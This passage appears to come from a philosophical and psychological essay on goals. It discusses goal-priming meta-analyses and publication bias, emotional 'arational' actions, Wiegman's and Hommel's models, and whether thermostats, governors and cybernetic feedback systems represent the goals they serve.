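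Researchers may leave disappointing studies unpublished, which would make the average effect in published studies too high. Dai and colleagues found signs of this, since published reports had larger effects than unpublished ones and small studies had larger effects than big ones. The estimate depends heavily on how one corrects for this bias.

| Estimate from Dai and colleagues | d |
|---|---|
| All effects, uncorrected | 0.37 |
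| Primes about achievement, intelligence or efficacy, uncorrected | 0.30 |
| Corrected for small studies, gentler method (PEESE) | 0.29 |
| Corrected for small studies, harsher method (PET) | 0.15 |
| Assuming severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Assuming severe selection for significant positive results | 0.03 |
| Preregistered studies only | 0.02 |

The harsher correction for small studies fits a straight line to the results:

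expected d = 0.15 + 0.99 × standard error

The standard error, which measures a study's imprecision, is roughly 2/√*N* for two equal groups with *N* people in all. The line gives an expected effect of about 0.38 for a study with 78 people, 0.21 for one with 1,000 people, and 0.15 for one of unlimited size. For primes closely connected with a behaviour or goal, the same method gives 0.10, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

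Dai and colleagues prefer to assume publication selection in either direction, because the results in their data run from negative to positive. But a researcher who expects the word "win" to improve performance seems more likely to abandon a study that shows no improvement than one that does, and if selection works that way, almost none of the effect remains. Their confidence also rests on a different method, which allows for several results coming from the same study and gives an effect of 0.14 even if significant results were 10,000 times more likely to be published than others.

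Only 13 of the effects come from preregistered studies, whose plans the researchers recorded in advance. Dai and colleagues consider this too few to be decisive and add that people who replicate studies can also make choices that hide a real effect. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), a critique of their meta-analysis, objects that they count successes without preregistration as evidence for priming and then explain away the preregistered failures. The confidence interval for the preregistered effects runs from −0.20 to 0.24, which is consistent with a small effect but not with an average of 0.37 in studies of this kind.

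The evidence from workplaces has the same weakness. In one experiment, call-centre staff who saw a photograph of a woman winning a race raised nearly 30 per cent more money. Shanks and Vadillo (2021), in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, combined 13 effects from field studies and found an average effect of 0.64. A correction for selective publication reduced it to 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.70. Another correction gave −0.71, which probably reflects bias in these studies more than any real harm from priming. Shanks and Vadillo also note that goals people adopt explicitly change their behaviour by only 0.34 on average, so it would be odd if a photograph had nearly twice that effect.

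*An updated meta-analysis of the primed goal-organizational behaviour relationship* adds more studies to the meta-analysis that Shanks and Vadillo criticised. It gives an overall effect of 0.44, almost the same as before. But if small, unsuccessful studies are missing, adding a few published studies will not correct the average.

Some primes probably affect what people do, but nobody has yet shown that achievement words in a puzzle reliably improve performance, let alone by as much as the 2001 experiment suggested.

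### Does the effect depend on value?

Even a small priming effect could be informative if it changed with the goal's value, as a goal's effects should. Weingarten and colleagues found stronger effects when participants valued the primed goal more, and apparently weaker ones after participants had a chance to satisfy it. Lucina likewise stops looking for water once she has drunk some.

Dai and colleagues found something closer to outcome devaluation. For primes linked to a behaviour, the estimated effect was 0.38 when experimenters left the value of the behaviour alone and −0.45 when they lowered it. So people did less of what the prime suggested when it had become less attractive. If the words had merely triggered a movement, the value of the behaviour should not have mattered.

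This evidence is limited, because only about one effect in ten came from a study that manipulated value. Raising the value made almost no difference (0.40). Dai and colleagues suggest that lowering it gives people a reason to control their behaviour. If so, the prime might still prompt the behaviour automatically, and a second goal, perhaps a conscious one, might hold it back.

### Selfish goals

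*The Selfish Goal* (Huang and Bargh, 2014) builds a general theory on the idea of unconscious goals. In this theory, each active goal changes how a person takes in information and what she is ready to do, in ways that promote that goal but not necessarily her overall interests. "Selfish" is a metaphor borrowed from the selfish gene. Neither genes nor goals want anything, but one can predict their effects by treating them as if they were interested only in themselves.

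The model has four principles.

1. Automaticity: goals can guide behaviour without awareness or conscious control.
2. Reconfiguration: the most active goal shapes the person's thinking and behaviour towards its own completion.
3. Similarity: conscious and unconscious goal pursuit have the same structure, because conscious pursuit evolved from the unconscious kind.
4. Inconsistency: as different goals become active, a person's behaviour over time may look contradictory.

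Suppose Lucina resolves in the morning to save money and hails an expensive taxi in the evening. On this model, she need not have a single plan that makes sense of both, because saving was the more active goal in the morning and getting home was the more active goal in the evening. This is plausible, but it would be just as plausible if she had been aware of both goals. So the inconsistency principle can hold even if the priming experiments fail, but the automaticity principle depends on the kind of evidence they were meant to provide.

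Huebner and Rupert, in *Massively representational minds are not always driven by goals, conscious or otherwise*, object to the word "goal". They think it belongs to an everyday way of classifying mental states that is likely to hold cognitive science back. The mind may contain many kinds of representation that motivate behaviour, and differences in people's social behaviour may depend on how many overlapping representations are active at once.

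Applied to the puzzles, this would mean that "win", "strive" and "master" each activate a separate representation that makes a person work slightly harder. Seven such words might have a noticeable effect even if nothing in the person represents doing well. Huang and Bargh could reply that separate representations would not keep someone working towards one result as circumstances change. But they might if they all pushed in the same direction. To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher would have to change the value of the outcome. If a single representation of doing well directs the effort, this change should affect everything the person does in order to do well. If many separate representations are responsible, the effects should be more uneven.

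If Huebner and Rupert are right, the primed person still has many representations that direct her behaviour. She lacks only the one that the representational claim requires, a representation of the outcome as a whole.

A further commentary, *Unconscious goals* (2014), accepts that goals exist but finds Huang and Bargh's definition ambiguous. The definition could refer to specific goals, which are the end-states of particular actions someone is about to perform, or to unspecific goals, which are the end-states of types of action, however the person brings them about. Lucina's goal of drinking from this glass is specific, while her goal of quenching her thirst is unspecific. *Unconscious goals* argues that comparing goals with genes leads Huang and Bargh towards specific goals, but that unspecific goals would make their theory stronger.

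The priming experiments support this criticism. Participants read "succeed" before they saw the puzzles they would do well on. If the word activated a goal, it must have been a general one, which they then applied to the puzzles. They could only have formed a specific goal, such as circling "butterfly", later. A theory that treated all goals as specific would leave out the goal that the words were supposed to activate.

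### What a person could be unaware of

The claim that someone pursues a goal unconsciously can deny her any of three things.

1. Awareness of the outcome: she has the result in mind, such as finding many words.
2. Awareness of the pursuit: she knows that she is trying to bring this result about.
3. Report and revision: she can tell someone what she is aiming at, and can reconsider it.

A person can be aware of a goal without being aware of what started or strengthened it. In the word-search experiments, the participants, primed or not, were told to find as many words as possible, so they had this outcome in mind, knew they were pursuing it and could have said so. If the earlier puzzle made the primed participants try harder, they did not know that it had. Similarly, Lucina may not know that a poster for salted peanuts has made her thirsty, but she knows she is thirsty.

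The usual check is a "funnelled debriefing", in which the experimenter asks people increasingly pointed questions about what the study was for and whether one task affected another. Harris and colleagues used one in both attempts and excluded a total of four people who had guessed the connection. These questions test whether people noticed the words' influence, so they don't establish whether people were trying to do well.

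Replication Index makes a related complaint about the wider literature. About 84 per cent of the effects in Dai and colleagues' data came from primes that people could see, and only 38 per cent came from studies with a funnelled debriefing. Visible words might influence people through ordinary conscious thoughts. But Dai and colleagues found about the same average effect for primes presented too briefly or faintly to notice (0.41) as for visible ones (0.36), and the debriefing made no difference. This counts somewhat against the complaint, though publication bias may have inflated all these averages. Even if a person doesn't notice the word "win", she may still be fully aware that she wants to win.

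The fishing game comes closer to testing whether people know they are pursuing a goal. Bargh and colleagues asked players afterwards how committed they had been to cooperating. The answers matched what players had done if the experimenters had told them to cooperate, but not if they had only read words about cooperation. This suggests that the second group could not report a goal that was influencing them. But they may have understood the question differently, since nobody had told them to cooperate, and a rating given after a game is a rough measure of what someone knew while playing.

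None of these experiments tests revision well. People who carried on after the signal to stop may have been slow to give up their goal, but consciously ambitious people also persist, and Bargh and his colleagues took the persistence as a similarity between conscious and unconscious goal pursuit.

Srinivasan (2014) suggests in *Are there really autonomous "unconscious" goals that drive behavior?* that revision might happen at the higher levels of a hierarchy of control loops, where he places conscious goals. The lower levels are nested inside the higher ones. Lucina's conscious goal of getting home would then govern many small adjustments of her legs and eyes that she never notices. If she remembers that she left her keys at work, she can change the goal, and the adjustments will follow. On this view, unconscious control is common but not autonomous in the way Huang and Bargh suppose.

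*Conscious thought does not guide moment-to-moment actions* argues that conscious thought serves social and cultural purposes instead of steering each action as it happens. It cites the 2001 experiments among its evidence that unconscious processes can start and regulate complex behaviour. If the priming effects are weak, that part of the argument is weak too.

Weak priming effects would not show that goals require awareness, since reading a few words might just be a poor way to give someone a goal. The person who wants for months to propose to her partner can say so when asked, so she lacks only continuous awareness of the outcome. To show that a goal can guide someone who lacks all three, an experimenter would need a person who adjusts her actions to reach an outcome, stops when it loses its value, and sincerely denies ever pursuing it.

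## A photograph torn in anger: purposeful action without a single goal

Jane hates Joan and is gouging the eyes out of a photograph of her. Unlike a primed person, who may not know that she has a goal, Jane knows exactly what she is doing. She means to do it, but she doesn't expect it to hurt Joan or achieve anything else, so it is unclear whether she has a goal at all.

The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse discussed this case in a 1991 paper on what she called arational actions. Her other examples include kicking a door that won't shut, ruffling a child's hair and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes. She held that people do such things intentionally but not for a reason, and that they would not do them if they weren't feeling anger, love or grief at the time.

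### Is wanting to do it enough?

Hursthouse was arguing against the Humean model, which explains every intentional action by a desire and a belief. For example, someone flicks a switch because he wants light and believes that this will produce it. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) points out that Hursthouse accepted this model for many emotional actions. A person who runs from a bull wants to stay alive and believes that running will help.

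Jane's case is harder because she seems to have no suitable belief. If she were trying to hurt Joan, she would have to believe that damaging a photograph hurts the person in it. She might instead want to express her hatred or enjoy herself. Hursthouse allowed that people sometimes have such aims, but thought they often act this way without them. In Hursthouse's view, Jane just wants to gouge out the eyes in the photograph, and her hatred of Joan explains why.

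Michael Smith replied in 1998 that Hursthouse had overlooked an obvious desire and belief. Jane wants to gouge out the eyes, and she believes she can do so by doing what she is doing. Smith admitted that this explains little until we learn where the desire came from, and he agreed that her hatred explains that. But he held that the desire and the belief are what make Jane's movements an action rather than something that merely happens to her.

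Both sides therefore agree that Jane wants to gouge out the eyes. Hursthouse's case shows at most that Jane has no *further* end, not that she represents no outcome at all.

Scarantino and Nielsen object that Smith's pair of a desire and a belief leaves out what makes an action emotional. A man with a fetish for his dead wife's clothes could roll around in them with the same desire and belief, but without grief. Smith could accept this, since he used the pair only to explain why the rolling is an action. Another of their examples, taken from Craig DeLancey, is a harder case for him. A man shoots the dog that attacked his daughter and keeps firing long after it is dead. If he had only wanted to kill the dog, he should have stopped. Smith could say that the man wanted to go on shooting, but one can find a desire to match any behaviour after the fact.

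Peter Goldie suggested that Jane really wants to scratch out Joan's own eyes, is too civilised to do it, and imagines doing it instead. This explains why she attacks a photograph of Joan, but Goldie conceded that it doesn't explain why people kick tables, which don't usually represent anyone. Scarantino and Nielsen add that Jane could imagine the attack and do nothing. On their account, hatred is an urgent tendency with the goal of hurting its object. When something blocks that goal, such as Jane's values or Joan's absence, the tendency leads to some other action. They compare Jane with a lioness that attacks a tree trunk after her cub has bitten her.

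### Two jobs for one representation

Wiegman (2020) argues in *Emotional Actions Without Goals* that people who deny that such actions have goals have not said clearly enough what a goal is. Without a definition, it is easy to find a goal behind almost any behaviour. He uses Smith's own remarks to define a goal as a single representation with two functions.

1. Selection: the agent chooses a behaviour because she has information that it will bring the world closer to the goal.
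2. Satisfaction: other things being equal, the behaviour stops once she registers that she has achieved the goal.

Someone who wants a cold beer and knows there is one in the fridge will walk to the fridge. If he knows the fridge is empty, he will pursue the same goal somewhere else. Once he knows he has drunk the beer, whatever he does next probably has another explanation. Wiegman predicts only that achieving a goal will normally end the behaviour, whereas Russell defines the goal as whatever ends it.

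One state could guide what an animal does while a different state determines when it stops. A thirsty mouse might choose what to drink by how it looks and smells, and stop drinking because of signals from its throat and gut. Its drinking would be well organised even if no state in the mouse represented the end of its thirst. Wiegman thinks appetites can work like this, though he develops the idea mainly for emotions.

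### Anger in four steps

Wiegman borrows a theory of anger from Aaron Sell, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who propose that people keep track of how much weight others give to their welfare. A neighbour who lets his dog foul Lucina's garden and doesn't clean up gives her welfare very little weight, since he leaves her with the mess to save himself a minute's work. If her anger is what Wiegman calls a simple emotion, it would work as follows.

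1. Appraisal: a mechanism compares the weight that someone gives her welfare with the weight she expects. A shortfall triggers anger.
2. Command: the anger produces an instruction to "move against" whatever is in her way. This instruction need not specify who caused the anger.
3. Execution: more general systems for planning and movement find a way to carry it out, such as hitting, spitting or slandering.
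4. Satisfaction: the anger subsides when the appraisal no longer finds a shortfall, for example after an apology.

The command sets the criteria for choosing an action, and the appraisal determines what will satisfy the anger. Evolution may have joined them because moving against people often makes them more considerate. But Lucina doesn't have to represent this connection or predict that a particular act will make someone more considerate. In Castelfranchi's terms, better treatment would be a function of her anger, not one of her goals.

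Wiegman supports the model with research on displaced aggression, including an experiment that Pedersen, Gonzales and Miller published in 2000. The experimenter provoked half the participants with difficult anagrams, jarring music and irritable demands to speak louder. The others had easy anagrams, soft music and neutral comments. An assistant then either made reading mistakes and politely told participants that they had scored below average, or read correctly and reported an average score. Participants rated the assistant, believing that the rating would affect her chances of a summer internship. Only those who had been provoked and then dealt with the clumsy assistant rated her badly.

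If these participants wanted to punish the assistant for her mistakes or her report, we would expect unprovoked participants to have punished her too. A desire to recover the status they had lost to the experimenter would also have given provoked participants a reason to mark down a competent assistant, but they didn't. On Wiegman's model, the provocation produced the command, and the clumsy assistant was the first person to get in the way. A defender of goals could answer that each annoyance was too small to make anyone want to punish the assistant, but the two together were enough. The experiment doesn't rule this out.

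Jane fits the model less well than someone who kicks a door. She chooses Joan's photograph rather than the nearest vase, so information about whom she hates must influence her choice. But damaging the photograph won't make Joan treat her any better, and Jane doesn't think it will. She may well still hate Joan afterwards.

### Describing the end more finely

Wiegman argues that Smith faces a dilemma. If anger always creates the same desire, such as a desire to raise one's status over an offender, that desire doesn't easily explain why people kick doors. If anger creates different desires on different occasions, Smith needs some way to predict them, because otherwise he is choosing each desire to fit the behaviour.

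Some psychologists still hope to explain all such behaviour by goals. *Moors’ Eliminativism Cross-Examined (2026)* criticises one such theory, on which emotional behaviour is simply behaviour directed at highly valued goals. *Behavioral Reluctance in Adopting Open Access Publishing* describes a framework of this kind, in which a person who notices that the world differs from an outcome she values can change the world, give up the goal or reinterpret what has happened. She tends to choose whichever option seems most useful. For this to explain Jane's behaviour, gouging the photograph must seem useful to her. Perhaps it makes her feel less powerless, but we would need evidence of that besides the gouging itself.

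Wiegman considers a better reply on Smith's behalf, that an angry person's goal is to move against whoever seems to be in her way. This would explain the experiment, because the clumsy assistant's report frustrated participants who wanted to do at least as well as average. It also meets the selection condition. In other experiments, angry participants have given hot sauce to people who dislike spicy food, or subjected people to blasts of noise. To choose such different acts, they must have expected each to be unpleasant for the target.

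Wiegman answers that moving against someone is only a sub-goal. A hiker on rough ground aims each foot at a particular spot, but she may still be wandering aimlessly. Similarly, an angry person can aim each blow without representing what would satisfy her anger. He cites Funk, McGeer and Gollwitzer, who found that punishing someone is satisfying if the wrongdoer responds to the message behind the punishment. If ending anger depends on that response, harming the target is not enough.

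However, this answer concedes a good deal to Smith. Suppose Jane picks up scissors because they will pierce the paper, and stops when the eyes are gone. One representation, of the photograph without its eyes, then explains both why she chooses the scissors and why she stops. Wiegman's argument works better for a longer outburst, in which Jane also slams a door and shouts at her brother, and no single outcome that she represents explains all three acts.

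Wiegman also describes how a person can acquire the missing goal. If Jane were angry with Joan and knew from experience that only an apology would calm her, she could ask Joan for one. The same outcome would then determine both what she did and when she stopped. Unlike Lucina, who could drink without thinking about her thirst as a desire, Jane would have to understand her own anger before she could have this goal.

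### Hommel's competing criteria

Wiegman's model separates choosing an action from being satisfied with the result. In his theory GOALIATH ("GOALs guide Intentional Actions THrough criteria"), Hommel proposes that even the choice depends on many states that may be largely unrelated.

On this theory, people store actions in "event files", which link a movement to its perceived effects. Someone who closes her hand around a cup for the first time, perhaps by accident, stores the movement together with codes for "grasp" and "cup". When these codes become active later, they tend to activate the movement too. The brain also uses them as an expectation, which it compares with the result of the movement.

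Event files that match the selection criteria compete, and the best match usually controls what a person does. A criterion is an active code for some feature, such as "edible" or "fast". Hunger activates some criteria, a lasting need for achievement or company activates others, and an experimenter's instructions can add more.

Suppose Jane's hatred, upbringing and impatience activate four criteria. The table gives each criterion an invented strength and, for each action, adds up the strengths of the criteria it meets.

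| Action | Violent (3) | Aimed at Joan (3) | Hurts nobody (4) | Quick (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find Joan and hit her | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gouge the photograph | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Kick the door | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Write Joan a long letter | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Gouging the photograph gets the highest total, so Jane does it. If she had no photograph, she would kick the door. Hommel doesn't claim that the brain adds numbers in this way, but the example shows how unrelated criteria can select an action even though none of them represents an end that the action serves.

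GOALIATH keeps the idea that people represent the effects of their actions and use these representations to choose what to do and to check the result, but it drops the idea of a single, coherent goal. Hommel calls the active criteria a "patchwork" whose parts may conflict, and he doubts that they form an orderly hierarchy or need a special place in the brain. He also rejects the idea that a decision suppresses every other goal.

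More controversially, Hommel thinks that the same mechanism produces habits and deliberate actions. That is hard to reconcile with Coutureau and Killcross's experiment, in which silencing a small brain region seemed to free rats from a habit. He could answer that silencing the region changed the strength of the criteria, but he would need to explain why it changed them in this particular way.

### Hommel's evidence

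Hommel reports no new experiment and relies on three groups of earlier findings, including the brain-imaging experiments with faces and houses. In related experiments, people started an action sooner when its expected effect matched it in position or meaning. People who press a wrong key often correct themselves at once, and if they don't, they respond more slowly on the next trial. This suggests that they compare what they did with what they expected. Finally, people act differently in the same surroundings, for example eating when hungry but not when full, so the surroundings alone cannot determine what they do.

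These findings support internal representations of outcomes, but they are as compatible with a single goal as with several. Hommel's case for a patchwork depends more on signs that competition continues after a decision. In one experiment, a cue told participants in advance which response to make, but they responded faster when the next stimulus appeared on the same side as the response. In another, other possible targets affected people's hand movements long after they had started reaching for one. These results show that several *responses* can be active together, but a participant in that state might still have the single goal of doing what the experimenter asked.

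Hommel also cites studies in which reading the names of fast animals made people act faster. He takes this to show that a single criterion, such as speed, can affect behaviour without a complete goal. But he acknowledges doubts about whether some priming results can be repeated.

Commitment is another difficulty, because a shifting set of criteria doesn't obviously explain how someone who decides to run a marathon can train for months while her moods and circumstances change. Hommel admits that psychologists lack a good account of how commitment works. He suggests that the relevant criteria become part of how a person represents herself, and that they would stay active because she perceives herself whenever she is awake. This would connect her goals with her self-image without requiring her to think "this is my goal".

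### No goal, or a goal in pieces?

Hommel gives an example of how several states might together make up a goal. A woman is hungry and wants to join her friends, who are going to the cinema. She invites them to dinner. Her hunger and her wish for company supply different criteria, but one outcome meets both. It seems natural to say that having dinner with her friends was her goal, even if no single state represented it before the criteria selected it.

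The angry participants are different if Wiegman is right about them. Better treatment from the experimenter would have satisfied their anger, but the command to move against someone led them to harm the assistant. The anger and the command did not work towards a shared outcome, so calling them parts of one goal would be misleading. The participants still had the smaller goal of giving the assistant a bad rating, and they presumably represented what they were doing.

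Jane also has a smaller goal, since she represents the gouged photograph and uses that representation to guide her hand. The representational claim is true of her for that outcome. But there may be no further outcome, in one state or several, that she is gouging it *for*.

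## A thermostat: when a controller represents what it brings about

Jane knew what she was doing to the photograph, but she may have had no further purpose. A thermostat, by contrast, clearly keeps a room at a steady temperature, but it is unclear whether anything inside the device represents that outcome.

Suppose Lucina sets the thermostat in her flat to 20°C. The device then repeats three steps.

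1. Measurement: a thermometer registers the temperature of the air.
2. Comparison: the device subtracts this reading from the set point, the reference value of 20°C. The result is the error.
3. Correction: if the reading is below the set point, the device turns the heating on. Otherwise it turns the heating off.

The correction changes the room's temperature, and so the next measurement. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the correction works against the error. Suppose the device takes a reading every ten minutes, and between readings the room warms by 1 degree if the heating is on and cools by half a degree if it is off. After an hour, Lucina turns the dial down to 17 and goes out.

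| Minutes | Set point | Reading | Error | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18.0 | 2.0 | On |
| 10 | 20 | 19.0 | 1.0 | On |
| 20 | 20 | 20.0 | 0 | Off |
| 30 | 20 | 19.5 | 0.5 | On |
| 40 | 20 | 20.5 | −0.5 | Off |
| 50 | 20 | 20.0 | 0 | Off |
| 60 | 17 | 19.5 | −2.5 | Off |

The room is at 19.5°C after 30 minutes and again after 60, but the heating comes on only the first time. The difference lies in the set point. Lucina can read and change it without touching anything else, just as she can with the time in her diary entry. So the set point has some features of an explicit representation. But she can also turn a tap's handle without touching anything else, and few people would say the handle represents a flow of water. It remains to be shown that the set point stands for a room at 20°C.

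### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine turning at a steady speed, and it has no dial. A vertical spindle turns with the engine's flywheel and carries two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so as they rise, the valve partly closes and the engine slows. If the engine turns too slowly, the arms drop, the valve opens and the engine speeds up.

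For example, suppose this rule describes the governor, with the valve opening as a percentage and the speed in turns per minute:

valve opening = 550 − 5 × speed

If driving the machines requires the valve to be half open, the engine's speed settles at 100, because 550 − 5 × 100 = 50. Then someone connects another machine, which raises the required opening to 60 per cent. Suppose that each second the speed changes by a tenth of the difference between the actual and required openings. The speed drops from 100 to 99, then 98.5, then 98.25, and levels off at 98, where the valve is 60 per cent open.

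The number 100 does not appear in the rule. The weights, arms, linkage and load together determined that speed, and no single part corresponds to it as the thermostat's dial corresponds to 20°C. But this difference is one of degree. If a mechanic lengthened one rod so that the 550 in the rule became 600, the engine would settle at 110 under the original load. The engineering textbook *Theory of Machines and Mechanisms* mentions that one advantage of electronic governors over mechanical ones is that their regulated speed is easy to change. An electronic governor can therefore have something like a set point while doing the same work as Watt's.

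Timothy van Gelder made the governor famous among philosophers in 1995 by arguing that it contains no representations. He denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. He argued that we should call something a representation only if this helps to explain how the system works, and that the usual explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers that an explanation can rely on representations without using the word. Steam pressure drives the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a mechanical linkage moves the valve. Bechtel thinks we understand why this combination works only when we see that the angle of the arms stands in for the flywheel's speed in controlling the valve.

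This dispute is about the engine's *current* speed. If Bechtel is right, the angle of the arms is like the thermostat's temperature reading, not its set point. A governor could represent how fast the engine is turning without representing how fast it should turn.

### Purpose as feedback

Some scientists have thought a feedback loop is itself enough for purpose. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces this idea to the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but the work led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing a gap between how things are and some other state.

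In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague, but thought it excluded many machines. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands do not move towards any particular final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target does have a purpose of its own, and its margin of error guides it. They held that all purposeful behaviour requires such negative feedback, because "some signals from the goal are necessary at some time to direct the behavior". Thephrase "at some time" is needed because a snake strikes at a frog too quickly for signals from the frog to correct the movement.

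Rosenblueth and colleagues supported the comparison between people and machines with a medical example. When someone with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water to her mouth, her hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. A machine that steers towards a moving light can fail in the same way if it overcorrects each time it overshoots. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control feedback in purposeful movement. The example is good evidence that people use feedback to carry out their purposes, but weaker evidence that feedback *is* purpose, because the patient means to drink throughout, even though her corrections take the glass away from her mouth.

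A more recent feedback theory defines the goal differently. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* argues that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their own perceptual inputs. On this view, a thermostat would control its own reading directly and the room's temperature only indirectly. If someone holds a candle under the thermometer, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. The same problem arose with thirst, where salted water relieved the mice without restoring the water in their bodies.

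### Searching for something that does not exist

A man who spends his life searching for an elixir of youth has a goal, even though no signals can come from an elixir that does not exist. Purpose therefore cannot require signals from the goal.

A defender of the feedback theory can answer that the signals need not come from the goal. Lucina's thermostat receives nothing from the temperature of 20°C. It responds to the air around it, and if the boiler breaks down, it goes on comparing readings with the set point even though the room never warms up. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, an early critical discussion of the 1943 paper, likewise explains negative feedback without mentioning a goal. On his account, the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object and oppose whatever it is doing. But then something other than the signals must determine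 what the goal is. In the thermostat this is the set point, and in the man the obvious candidate is a representation of the elixir.

Many feedback theorists wanted to avoid that conclusion. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains that they hoped to find the goal in the pattern of behaviour. They held that a system is directed towards an outcome if its behaviour is plastic and persistent. Plastic behaviour reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent behaviour compensates for disturbances along the way. A falcon hunting in a field shows both, but so does a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl from almost anywhere it is dropped. The philosopher Ernest Nagel added a condition to exclude cases like the marble. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure. He also notes that Nagel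 and the biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed about what makes behaviour goal-directed, but both assumed they already knew which behaviour was goal-directed.

The missing elixir is also a problem for this view, because a search that never succeeds has no successful outcomes to form a pattern. Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing comes. Its crouching fits other goals just as well as it fits catching a mouse. The natural repair is to say that catching a mouse is the cat's goal because the cat would chase a mouse if one appeared.

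Tugby describes two problems with the repair.

1. A cat can have the goal when the statement about what would happen is false. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and it would lose interest in the mouse. It is still waiting for a mouse now.
2. The statement can be true when the cat does not have the goal. If a bowl of cream appeared, the cat would go after the cream, but it is not crouching there for cream.

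Adding that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles is little help, because nobody can list every possible obstacle, and the statement becomes trivial if an obstacle is simply anything that prevents the catch. Tugby doubts that any such analysis will succeed and explores the idea that being directed towards a goal is a real property of some systems, which explains how they would behave rather than just being a fact about how they would behave.

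Another view is that a system's goal is whatever it represents as its goal state, whether or not it ever gets there. Tugby objects that it is hard to see how simple systems could literally have such representations. This objection is reasonable for the marble and perhaps the governor, but weaker for the cat, because an experimenter could feed it mouse meat until it was full and see whether it left the hole.

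We may therefore do best to recognise two kinds of goal-directedness. *Implicit* goal-directedness is a matter of causes and effects alone, as when a system's behaviour reliably converges on a result from many directions. *Explicit* goal-directedness requires a representation of the goal state. The same animal can have different implicit and explicit goals. Imagine a trained hawk that goes on hunting rabbits to please a master who has disappeared for good. Its flights converge on rabbits, so catching them is an implicit goal. They cannot converge on pleasing the master, so the hawk can have that goal only by representing it. The same is true of the man with the elixir, and of anyone who tries to build a physically impossible machine.

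A thermostat has at least an implicit goal, because the temperature returns to about 20°C after someone opens a window. Whether it also has an explicit goal depends on whether its set point is a representation.

### Saving fuel

Lucina's heating system also saves fuel, as its designers intended. It would burn far more if it switched off only when the room was stifling. One might therefore say that the system has two goals, a warm room and a low fuel bill.

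In *For a science of layered mechanisms*, Castelfranchi (2014) calls saving fuel a "pseudo-goal". The system works in a way that saves fuel, but nothing in it represents low consumption, checks for it or acts to achieve it. The set point is different because it governs the cycle of measurement and correction. The heating comes on if the room gets colder, but the system does nothing if the boiler becomes less efficient and burns twice as much fuel. An engineer could make saving fuel a real goal, in Castelfranchi's sense, by adding a fuel meter, a limit and a way of turning the heating down when consumption exceeds the limit.

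Castelfranchi thinks that people have pseudo-goals too. Economists often say that people aim to maximise their expected utility, roughly the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Castelfranchi accepts that people often choose this way, but he holds that they want esteem, power or love, and that maximising is how the mechanism for choosing among these goals works. He says the same about keeping one's beliefs consistent, because people reject implausible information without usually intending to make their beliefs cohere.

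Pseudo-goals are easy to confuse with biological functions, but behaviour with a real goal can also have a function. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of plankton that move up and down each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that this movement keeps the light around them roughly constant, so Wright took constant light to be its goal. He thought its function was to supply the plankton with oxygen, though Okasha thinks it more likely that the movement evolved because it helps them avoid predators. In either case, what the movement regulates is different from the benefit that explains why it evolved.

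### Ward's criterion

Castelfranchi treats the set point as a represented goal. A sceptic will ask why it is not just a part that affects when the heating comes on. Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) offers a general way to answer such questions.

The challenge in her title comes from William Ramsey, who argued in 2007 that anyone who calls an internal state a representation must explain what job it does that makes it one. A good answer should fit things we ordinarily regard as representations, such as maps, without making representations too common. The immune system reliably responds to infections, for example, but Ramsey saw no reason to say that it represents them.

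Ward observes that this debate has mostly concerned states that carry information about the world. She asks the same question about directive states, which shape what a system does. Some directive states, such as intentions, are clearly representations. So are some things outside the mind, such as furniture assembly instructions and the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner that show travellers where to stand. Other directive states are what Ward calls triggers, which reliably cause a particular behaviour without representing it.

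1. The heart: its contractions make the blood carry oxygen and nutrients around the body, but it would be strange to say that the heart tells the blood to do this.
2. A motoneuron: this nerve cell runs from the spinal cord to a muscle. When it fires, the muscle tends to contract, but the firing does not represent the command "contract".

Most theories of representation were designed with perception in mind, so they don't help much in separating triggers from representations. On one popular theory, a state represents a bagel only if it can occur when no bagel is present, or when bagels look different under different lighting. Ward takes from such theories the idea that a representation helps to keep something constant while other things vary. In perception, a person recognises the same bagel although its appearance varies, and in action she can bring about the same outcome even when it requires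 different movements.

In Ward's example, a state of a monkey's premotor cortex, the brain area that prepares movements, causes the monkey to grasp an object. The movements differ depending on where the hand starts, whether the object is slippery and whether a finger is injured. If we say that the state represents grasping, we can explain how the monkey manages to grasp things in such different conditions, whereas saying only that it causes a certain contraction of the fingers misses what these occasions have in common. A person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner works the same way on a larger scale, because she might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden.

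On Ward's criterion, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to bringing about an outcome and that contribution is decouplable from any particular behaviour. "Decouplable" means that the state could bring about the outcome through different behaviours. A premotor state that has always produced the same grasping movement still qualifies if it would produce another movement after the loss of a finger.

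"Specific" means, roughly, that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. Without this requirement, too many states would count as representing an outcome. For example, the cerebellum helps a person keep her balance while she throws a ball, and it can do so in many ways. But its balancing states contribute to almost everything she does on her feet, so they do not represent throwing a ball.

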